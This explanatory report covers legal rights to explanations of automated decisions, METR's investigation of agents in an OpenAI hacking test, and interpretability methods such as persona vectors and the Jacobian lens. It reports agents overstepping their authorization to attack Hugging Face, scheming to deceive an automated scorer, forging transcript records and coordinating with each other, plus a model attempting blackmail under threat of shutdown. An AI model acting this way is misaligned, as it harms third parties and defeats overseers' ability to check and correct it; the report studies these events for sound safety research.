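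## What kinds of explanation does wide deployment call for?

A researcher studying a circuit in GPT-2 small chooses her own question, but once companies use models to screen job applicants, rate borrowers or work for days on software, other people start asking questions too, and few of them have access to the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explaining a network from explaining the result it gives in a task, such as a medical diagnosis. Mechanistic researchers try to explain the network, while most people affected by a deployed model want an explanation of its result.

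### Who asks, and what they can see

*Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition in which an explanation is always for a particular audience. It suggests token scores, activations and circuits for developers debugging a model. A doctor needs a clear rationale with some indication of uncertainty, and a patient needs a simple account in everyday words. The paper groups regulators and auditors with the system's owner, and suggests logs, counterfactuals and reproducible justifications for them.

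People in that last group have very different access. An owner can open the logs at any time, and a regulator can often demand them, but an outside auditor usually sees only what the company agrees to share. The table separates auditors from regulators and adds what each audience can typically see.

| Who asks | Typical question | Access | Explanation that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does this error occur, and will a fix hold? | Weights, activations, training data, logs | Circuits for a narrow fault, concepts or whole action sequences for a broad one |
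| Auditor | Does the system behave as the company claims? | What the company agrees to share | Patterns across many cases, with raw records to check them |
| Regulator | Did the company follow the law? | What the law allows it to demand | The general procedure, with enough detail to verify it |
| Affected person | Why did I get this result, and can I contest it? | Her own data and the company's explanation | One or two causes of a single decision, in plain language |

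Developers don't always need the most detailed explanation. Finding the circuit that averages a signal for opening brackets helped researchers predict a model's errors on long lists. But if a hiring system rejects academics because the software cuts off their list of referees, a developer who starts by studying circuits will waste her time.

### What the EU's highest court requires

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case at the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how it had assessed her, the company gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court, this information indicated that her credit was very good, which is hard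 to reconcile with the refusal.

The Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company cannot avoid this duty by saying that its system is complicated.

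The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement, while "concise" and "intelligible" favour more abstract explanations. A printout of a model's weights would be neither concise nor intelligible. The employer's claim that she rejected the chess player for lack of management experience would probably fail the faithfulness requirement.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose much more, including the formula, the value it gave the woman on each factor, and a list of other scores from the year around hers so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice suggested that the Austrian court could accept a simpler explanation as sufficient, one that told her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

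This is a counterfactual explanation, and anyone who can run a model on altered inputs can produce one. The employer could tell the chess player how much less likely a rejection would have been without the line about the club. Such a statement is easy to test, and it answers the kind of contrastive question that Miller describes.

A true counterfactual can still mislead. Suppose a lender requires 600 points and an applicant has 540. Being ten years older would add 60 points, and so would living in a different district. If the lender mentions only her age, she won't learn that a different address would also have qualified her. The judgment doesn't specify which variations a company should report.

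The ruling also doesn't require companies to disclose the full algorithm, use any particular interpretability method or identify a mechanism inside a network. A company that uses a scorecard only has to put the formula into plain words, because the formula is the procedure "actually applied". Nobody can yet state a language model's procedure in that way. A company could describe its instructions to the model and report how the output changes with the input, but the ruling leaves open whether this would be enough.

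Companies that claim trade secrets must give the protected information to a supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person seeking access may see. The same case can call for two explanations, a short one for that person and one detailed enough for an authority to check. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow rules like Austria's, which generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. The ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

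The judgment concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, which limits the right. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. The right may not apply if a recruiter reads the model's recommendation and then decides for herself.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act separately gives people the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, if it was based on a high-risk AI system's output. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, stresses that the duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that used the output, and not on the provider that built the model. The duty appears to apply even when a person makes the final decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*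 notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so a case like the Austrian one could come under both laws.

The duty to explain falls on the deployer. An employer who buys access to a model knows what instructions she gave it but can usually test it only from outside, and Article 86 doesn't require the provider to explain the model's activations to a job applicant. Most of the explanations the two laws call for can come from outside the model, so neither law creates much direct demand for accounts of its circuits or features. An authority that doubts an explanation might still want evidence from inside the model.

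In 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new dates are December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the exact date for Annex III as 2 December 2027.

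*Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026 and that the amendments postpone only certain obligations and types of system. Article 86 gives affected people a right that depends on whether the system counts as high-risk. Readers would therefore need to check how the amended text treats Article 86 before assuming that people can already rely on this right or that they must wait until December 2027. The GDPR right doesn't depend on these dates.

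### Better decisions or only more trust?

People can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't help them. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues recommend testing whether explanations help people perform better, find errors, predict the model's behaviour, and trust the model to the right degree. They illustrate their framework with case studies in fields such as law and healthcare, and they list validation among the open challenges.

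Researchers can't answer these questions by surveying people about whether they trust the system. The following example uses invented numbers to show how an experiment could separate trust from accuracy. Suppose a recruiter reviews 100 recommendations to invite or reject an applicant, and 80 are correct.

| Condition | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Recruiter's correct decisions |
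|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Persuasive explanation | 78 | 18 | 80 |
| Useful explanation | 78 | 5 | 93 |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance from 80% to 96%, but the number of correct decisions stays the same because the additional acceptances are split equally between good and bad advice. To test whether an explanation's content matters, an experimenter could show some recruiters a fluent but false one. If it raised acceptance as much as the true one, the recruiters would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

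The Court of Justice describes the main purpose of a rejected applicant's right to an explanation as enabling her to express her view and contest the decision. A good test of an explanation would therefore measure whether wrongly rejected applicants who receive it succeed more often in contesting the decision. Trust is the wrong goal here, because an explanation that made everyone content with their rejections would score well on trust but defeat the purpose of the law.

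### Explaining a series of actions

A chatbot's reply or a credit score is a single output, whereas an agent is a program that takes a series of actions, sometimes over days. A language model chooses an action, such as running a command, receives the result and chooses again. Someone investigating an accident involving agents wants to know why they pursued a course of action, and explaining any one step may not be enough.

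A case from July 2026 shows the difference. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave each other messages. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

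METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to explain why. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for six days on behalf of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

A local explanation of why a particular agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face might be that it had just read a message reporting that such files worked. Even if true, this doesn't explain why the agent wanted to get in. METR's account starts about two days earlier, when agents worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into anything. Their reasoning text shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify flags obtained this way. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and many hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face.

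As far as METR could tell, this expectation was false. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. So there is a short answer to why they attacked another company instead of handing in the flag, but finding it requires following events over several days.

Explaining the behavior of widely deployed models also requires looking at more than one agent. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received assignments traceable to a single coordinating agent. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others information about the scorer. An observer who read only one of these transcripts might mistake such an experiment for a malfunction, but the agents' messages show that it was planned.

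Token-level methods are a poor fit for explaining these agents, many of which ran for days. Reading an attribution graph for every token is impractical even for a 300-token reply. A circuit might still help a developer understand one crucial decision, but she would first have to find that decision.

### What METR's records could show about motives

METR's two main sources were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning text, often many millions of tokens each. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They also searched the transcripts for the action that produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

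Three people couldn't read all this in six days, so they used about $400,000 worth of free credits to have agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. These agents classified the apparent reasons of 100 attackers that had joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
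| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Each agent had 3.7 of these reasons on average, so naming only one would leave out a good deal. When the analysis agents had to pick a main reason, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the attackers and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully and considers the two motives hard to tell apart. The difference still matters in practice, because a company could respond to agents that mainly wanted answers by protecting the answers better, but this would do little about agents that wanted to deceive the scorer.

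The agents' behaviour supports the scorer explanation independently of what they wrote about their reasons. Before the attack, some of them had set up programs to send back details of the scoring process after they submitted their work. An auditor can also find evidence in the transcripts, without examining activations, that agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

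### What the records left open

Reasoning text doesn't necessarily reveal what caused an action, and in this case even the record of actions was partly false. Some agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These were all small tests and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out subtler cases. An investigator who relies on transcripts needs a record that the agents can't alter.

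The analysis agents were another weak point. They missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so METR was partly using a model to explain its own behaviour. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but weren't confident they would have detected it. They think a human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, although no human could have covered the same material in six days.

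OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR said the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its findings.

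The most serious gap was that METR couldn't run the main model, an internal research model that about 95% of the agents used. OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. With access, a researcher could restart an agent from a point shortly before the attack, tell it that nobody would check its transcript, and see whether it submitted the flag instead. If most agents did, that would be much stronger evidence for METR's explanation than more transcripts would be. This experiment would resemble the interventions researchers use to test circuits, except that it would change a belief instead of an activation.

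Even this experiment wouldn't explain where the agents' tendencies came from. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might account for how readily they took orders from each other, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

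## How are concepts and character traits read from a model's activations?

METR had to infer the agents' motives from what they wrote and did. A researcher who can run a model herself can also look for a concept such as deception in its activations. Most methods for doing this assume that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly it represents the concept. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis.

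### Why a concept might be a direction

An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space is another list of 4,000 numbers. The dot product $h \cdot v$, which multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, measures how far an activation $h$ extends along a direction $v$. A network can make this measurement with little computation because each neuron in an MLP begins by computing a weighted sum of the same kind.

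Barez and colleagues trace the idea that many units can together represent a concept to Hinton and colleagues (1986). *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) points to later research on word vectors, which can be added and subtracted to give results that match the words' meanings. In the best-known example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". This works only if the difference between male and female is roughly the same vector for different words. Changing an activation along a direction gives better evidence, because it can change the model's behaviour in the expected way, as with Claude 3 Sonnet's code-error feature.

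Some concepts need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use the circle for sums such as "two days after Monday". A single direction can't represent this well, because the last day of the week has to be next to the first. A single direction may still be enough for many of the concepts people care about.

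Directions can also interfere with each other. A space with 4,000 dimensions can hold only 4,000 perpendicular directions, and networks seem to represent more concepts than that. Suppose the directions for "deception" and "fiction" both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.1. If a story activates the fiction direction with a strength of 20, this adds 2 to the deception reading, even if nobody in the story deceives anyone.

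### How to find and test a direction

To find a direction for honesty, a researcher can follow five steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as the same question with an instruction to answer honestly or dishonestly.
2. Run the model on both sets and record its activations at the same layer.
3. Average each set and subtract one average from the other.
4. Take the dot product of a new activation with this direction and compare it with a threshold.
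5. Add or remove the direction while the model runs, and see whether its behaviour changes.

Suppose the activations have only two entries, and the honest ones average (3, 1) and the dishonest ones (1, 2). The direction is

$$v = (3,1) - (1,2) = (2,-1).$$

The honest average scores $2 \times 3 - 1 = 5$ on this direction, and the dishonest average scores $2 \times 1 - 2 = 0$. The midpoint between them, (2, 1.5), scores 2.5. A new activation of (2, 1) scores 3, slightly above the midpoint's score, so the researcher reads it as honest.

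This reading shows that the activation resembles the honest examples, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the direction. To test that, the researcher can subtract half of $v$ from the activation, which moves it to (1, 1.5) and its score to 0.5. If the model then starts to lie, the direction affects its behaviour.

Removing a direction needs more care. Using the formula for amnesic probing, she would change (2, 1) to (0.8, 1.6), which scores 0. The average dishonest activation also scores 0, so the model might begin to lie because the edit pushed it towards dishonesty rather than because it lost information about honesty. A more neutral edit would move the activation to (1.8, 1.1), which scores 2.5.

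### From stripes to honesty

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). To find a vector for "striped", they collected striped pictures and random ones, and trained a linear classifier to tell the model's activations for the two sets apart. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They calculated how the model's score for a class such as "zebra" would change if an activation moved slightly along the vector. If the zebra score would rise for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the concept score for that class is 0.8.

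Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, object that such a sensitivity doesn't show whether the concept is necessary or sufficient for the output. The classifier might still answer "zebra" without stripes. They erase concepts from the activations and search for the smallest sets that are enough to preserve the answer, or whose erasure changes it. For some pictures of ships, keeping "harbour" and erasing every other concept preserved the answer. For others, the answer changed only when they erased both the picture's resemblance to a bay and its lack of resemblance to countryside. Erasing one concept at a time would have wrongly suggested that neither mattered.

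Thirty concepts can form about a billion sets. To make the search practical, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the classifier away from its original answer, and they report evidence that this is reasonable. Erasing one concept can still change the strength of others, so the results depend on the erasure method.

Zou and colleagues applied the approach to large language models and called it representation engineering. They divided it into reading, which locates a concept, and control, which changes it. For a concept such as morality, they show the model a text and ask how much morality is in it. For something the model does, such as lying, they compare a prompt that requires lying with one that doesn't.

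They mostly worked without labels, using principal component analysis instead of subtracting averages. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Working without labels avoids the biases of human annotators, which could matter for concepts that people understand poorly. But the direction of greatest variation depends on the prompts and may not represent the intended concept.

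Zou and colleagues increased a model's honesty in this way and raised its accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular falsehood. This was a large improvement for 2023, but it is weaker evidence that they had found honesty in particular, because a model that has learned a myth as true and repeats it is being honest but is still scored as wrong.

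### Character traits

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the procedure for character traits. A user supplies a trait's name and a short description, and a language model writes the contrasting instructions, the questions and a scoring guide. The program collects replies under both kinds of instruction, averages the activations over each reply, and takes the difference between the averages for the two kinds. The main experiments covered three traits, labelled evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and hallucination (making up facts). The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both much smaller than the leading commercial models.

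Adding a trait's vector made the replies show more of the trait. The researchers could also predict how strongly a reply would show the trait from the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. This worked mainly for telling different kinds of instruction apart, and less well for comparing replies to similar instructions.

The researchers then trained the models further on various datasets, including some with wrong answers to mathematics problems. The more a model's activations moved along a trait's vector, the more its behaviour shifted towards that trait. The researchers could use this to pick out training examples likely to cause unwanted changes in behaviour.

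In one remedy, the researchers added the vector for the unwanted trait during training and stopped adding it afterwards. They reasoned that if the vector already supplied the shift that the training data would cause, training would change the weights less in that direction. This limited the change in character and harmed the models' general abilities less than subtracting the vector after training did.

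These vectors depend on how the researchers elicited each trait. For hallucination, they instructed the model to make things up, so the resulting direction may represent deliberate invention, whereas the errors that affect users are mostly mistakes that resemble sincere answers. Researchers could test this by collecting wrong answers that the model gives under ordinary instructions and checking whether they score higher along this direction than correct answers to equally difficult questions.

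### Simple directions against autoencoders and prompts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering several hundred concepts in two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the detection test, each method had to tell texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't. In the steering test, the model had to follow an instruction while bringing in the concept. A language model graded each reply for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and a zero on any of the three made the total score zero. This rule matters because adding too much of a direction can make the model repeat one word endlessly.

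Simple supervised directions, such as the difference between average activations, were among the best methods for detection. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by further training. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

The comparison favours methods that learn from labelled examples, as did Google DeepMind's test of autoencoders on harmful messages. An autoencoder also scores lower if its features are labelled wrongly. Prompting has an advantage because developers train models to follow instructions. It is therefore the sensible choice for a developer who wants replies to mention a topic. For a model that might conceal something when asked, prompting is less useful and the detection results matter more.

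### The Jacobian lens

All the methods so far, except autoencoders, need a researcher to name the concept first. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2026) instead computes a direction for every token in a model's vocabulary. Each direction records how a small change to an activation would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

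A Jacobian is a table of such effects. It gives the rate at which each entry of one vector changes with each entry of another. The researchers calculate it between the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ and the final layer's activation at the same or a later position $t'$, then average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr).$$

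The model itself uses the table $W_U$ to turn a final activation into token scores, so applying the lens amounts to replacing all the layers after $\ell$ with a single multiplication by an averaged matrix. The result is a ranked list of words. Averaging over prompts matters because the effects on a single prompt also reflect what that prompt happens to require.

The older logit lens leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies $W_U$ directly. This works fairly well near the end of a network, but less well in earlier layers, which represent information differently.

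When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers, although the model wrote only the answer. A tester also gave the model fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model's reply didn't mention the results, but the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model processed them. This suggests that the model had classified the results as a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model.

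The researchers call these directions J-lens vectors. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, combining enough of these vectors can reproduce almost any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of points that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive weights. The part of the activations that lies in the J-space typically accounts for less than 10% of their variation.

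### Swapping one thought for another

Gurnee and colleagues test whether the model uses these vectors by swapping the amounts of two concepts in an activation and leaving the rest unchanged. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it has 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" after the swap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After the swap it answered 6, though neither animal appeared in the prompt or the answer. On 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

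The "spider" vector might contain some of the answer "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model works out the animal before the number of legs.

They also represented each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split each average into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped these separately in 90 questions.

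| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept's variance | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part | Roughly 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | Roughly 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original values | Roughly 85–90% | 6% |

The small J-space part produced most of the effect, and much of the remainder's effect seems to have passed through the J-space at later layers. But the researchers chose the J-lens vectors for their average effect on the output, so these vectors have some built-in advantage over other directions in this comparison.

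A test of what the swaps *don't* change gives stronger evidence. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Writing Spanish also requires information about the language, but evidently not the copy that the model uses to answer questions.

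Similarly, the model can break lines of text at the right width without any number words appearing in the lens. If someone asks the model how long a line is, number words do appear, and swapping them changes its answer.

### What the workspace claim rests on

According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain's many specialised processes work mostly unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace they can all use. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role in language models. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

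Part of their case is that the same vector serves many purposes. Swapping the "France" vector for the "China" vector changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 question types, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling their strength raised this to 101. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the vectors for number tokens don't match how the model represents small numbers.

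The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. At the heaviest setting, accuracy fell nearly to zero on questions with an unspoken intermediate step but hardly changed on multiple-choice tests and sentiment judgments. Performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps, as one would expect if writing them down reduced the need to hold them internally.

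A workspace should also have limited capacity and wide influence. About 25 J-lens vectors were active at a time, but many of them corresponded to aspects of the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at once. MLP layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. These properties held only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. In earlier layers the lens's output makes little sense, and the researchers don't know whether this is a fact about the model or a failure of the lens.

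Anthropic invited outside comments and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the human workspace.

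Gurnee and colleagues later tested this by blending the vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it switched sharply to one country or the other. This answers part of the objection, but within a single run a transformer still lacks the feedback loops that sustain information in the human workspace.

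Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, separates the comparison with the brain from the claim that models keep intermediate results in a "cognitive space" that the lens partly reveals. He finds the evidence for a cognitive space compelling and doesn't judge the comparison. Separating the two seems right, because the swaps would be just as informative if global workspace theory were wrong about people.

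Nanda's group replicated the main findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, though several effects were weaker or less clear. On questions that depend on an unstated intermediate answer, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate one. He attributes this to the set of facts that Qwen could handle. The evidence that models reason through these intermediate answers will still come mostly from Anthropic's models until someone repeats the test with better questions.

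### When a direction tracks something else

A difference between averages includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the first entry represents honesty and the second represents answer length. The dishonest answers happened to be longer, so the direction (2, −1) partly measures length. A long but honest answer at (3, 4) scores $6 - 4 = 2$, which is below the threshold of 2.5, so the researcher misclassifies it as dishonest.

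She could match the answers for length before computing the direction. If both sets averaged 1.5 on the second entry, the direction would be (2, 0), and the long honest answer would score 6, above the threshold of 4. But she can only match properties she has thought of. A more general precaution is to test the direction on examples that separate the concept from properties likely to accompany it, such as short lies, long truths and sincere mistakes.

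Intervention doesn't automatically solve this problem, because adding (2, −1) changes both honesty and length. It can also create a new problem, as in an experiment where Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the share of runs in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

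The researchers conclude that recognising a test helped restrain the model. Nanda suggests instead that the edit mainly stops the model from *writing* that it is in a test, and that its later reasoning builds on what it has written. But in about 52 of the original runs, the model didn't mention a test and still never attempted blackmail. At the rate seen after the edit, one would expect three or four attempts in those runs. This is modest evidence against Nanda's explanation. A better experiment would block the same words in the output without changing the activations, and count the attempts again.

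### New kinds of input and concepts nobody named

A direction that works on the prompts used to find it may fail on others, either because the threshold is wrong or because the direction no longer separates honest from dishonest activations. Suppose French text shifts every activation by (−1, 1). The honest average becomes (2, 2) and scores 2, while the dishonest average becomes (0, 3) and scores −3. With the old threshold of 2.5, both count as dishonest, but the scores are still 5 apart, so a new threshold of −0.5 would separate them. If the scores overlapped completely, no threshold would help and the researcher would need another direction. She can find out which problem she has by testing the direction on labelled examples of a kind she didn't use to find it.

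For safety work, the most troubling new inputs are those that trigger a harmful behaviour the model has practised. The line-breaking experiment shows that practised computations can bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a sufficiently practised harmful behaviour might do so too, so they don't treat an empty readout as proof of good intentions.

The objection that researchers find only what they look for applies most to directions built from contrasting prompts and least to sparse autoencoders. The Jacobian lens falls in between, since it covers the whole vocabulary but nothing outside it. Nanda says a prompt injection wouldn't have occurred to him when he first read the conversation about the fabricated search results. This is a good reason to use the lens to suggest hypotheses, though he also expects many false alarms.

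One way to measure this ability is to hide an unusual tendency in a model and see whether investigators can find it. Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on a model trained to write malicious code, and the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". But they already knew what they had hidden, and Nanda warns that such training can make a model focus unusually heavily on one subject. A fairer test would use investigators who don't know what was hidden and would include some unaltered models, so that it measures false alarms as well as discoveries.

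The lens also outputs words without showing how they relate to each other. Before Sonnet 4.5 replied to the blackmail emails, the readout included "leverage", "assassination" and "murder", yet the model attempted no blackmail in any of the unedited runs. The words could stand for a plan, a fear or the subject of the emails. Similarly, "deceive" and "user" could mean that the model is deceiving the user or the reverse. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would have to change the activations and observe what the model does.

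## How far can explanations in ordinary language be trusted?

Anyone can read a sentence, and a sentence can state how concepts relate to each other, which the Jacobian lens's lists of words can't. Researchers have therefore had language models write explanations of neurons, activations and their own answers. But language models are very good at writing plausible text, so they can produce a convincing explanation whether or not it is true.

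### Labels for neurons and features

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. For each neuron, GPT-4 first writes a short explanation of what the passages that strongly activate it have in common. It then uses only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a passage, on a scale from 0 to 10. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

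Suppose a neuron responds to mentions of George Orwell's novel *1984*, and GPT-4 labels it "years in the 1980s".

| Token | He | read | 1984 | by | Orwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.875, which is very high even though the label is wrong. A sentence about someone born in 1984 would expose the mistake, because GPT-4 would predict a strong activation but the neuron would not respond. So the score depends on which passages the researchers use.

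Most of the real labels scored much lower. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, a third of one percent, had labels that scored 0.8 or more, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025). Even a careful label can score low. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short label fits them, and the simulating model may misapply a good label. Researchers have since used the same procedure on the features of sparse autoencoders, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet study.

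Feldhus and Kopf sort the ways of evaluating such labels into five families: simulation, input-based tests, output-based tests, comparison with a known answer, and human judgment. Input-based tests check whether the feature responds to new texts that fit the label and stays inactive on texts that don't. Output-based tests change the feature's strength and check whether the model's output shifts as the label predicts. Only output-based tests give evidence about how the feature affects the model's output, and most automated measures were still correlational in 2025.

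Correlation between a label and a feature's activity is a weak test of an explanation. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can find describable features even in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. A label may fit such a feature well because the texts that activate it have something in common, without describing any computation that training produced.

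*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a newer method that trains a language model to label a feature from its direction alone, without example texts. The researchers insert the direction into the model's own activations. The method avoids the problem of choosing passages, but someone still has to check the label against the feature's behaviour.

### Asking questions about an activation

A label describes one component across many texts. An activation verbaliser instead describes a single activation from one token of one text.

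The simplest version, Patchscopes, needs no training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced it in 2024. A researcher runs a model on a text and stores one activation. She then writes a second prompt that sets up a pattern, such as "Paris: capital of France. Einstein: German-born physicist. x:". While the model processes "x", she replaces its activation there with the stored one. If the stored activation came from the word "Everest", the model may continue with "highest mountain on Earth". Barez and colleagues describe this as using the language model to explain its own intermediate representations.

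However, the model still produces the continuation by predicting the next token. The pattern calls for a short description, so the model will produce one even if the activation contains very little information. The model also hasn't been trained to process activations from a late layer inserted at an early one.

LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains a second model to answer questions about a model's activations. The researchers need activations they already know something about, so they write a prompt that determines the correct answer. For example, a user asks an assistant to work a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response. The researchers store an activation from the conversation and ask the second model questions about it, such as how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics, and the second model is trained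 to match it.

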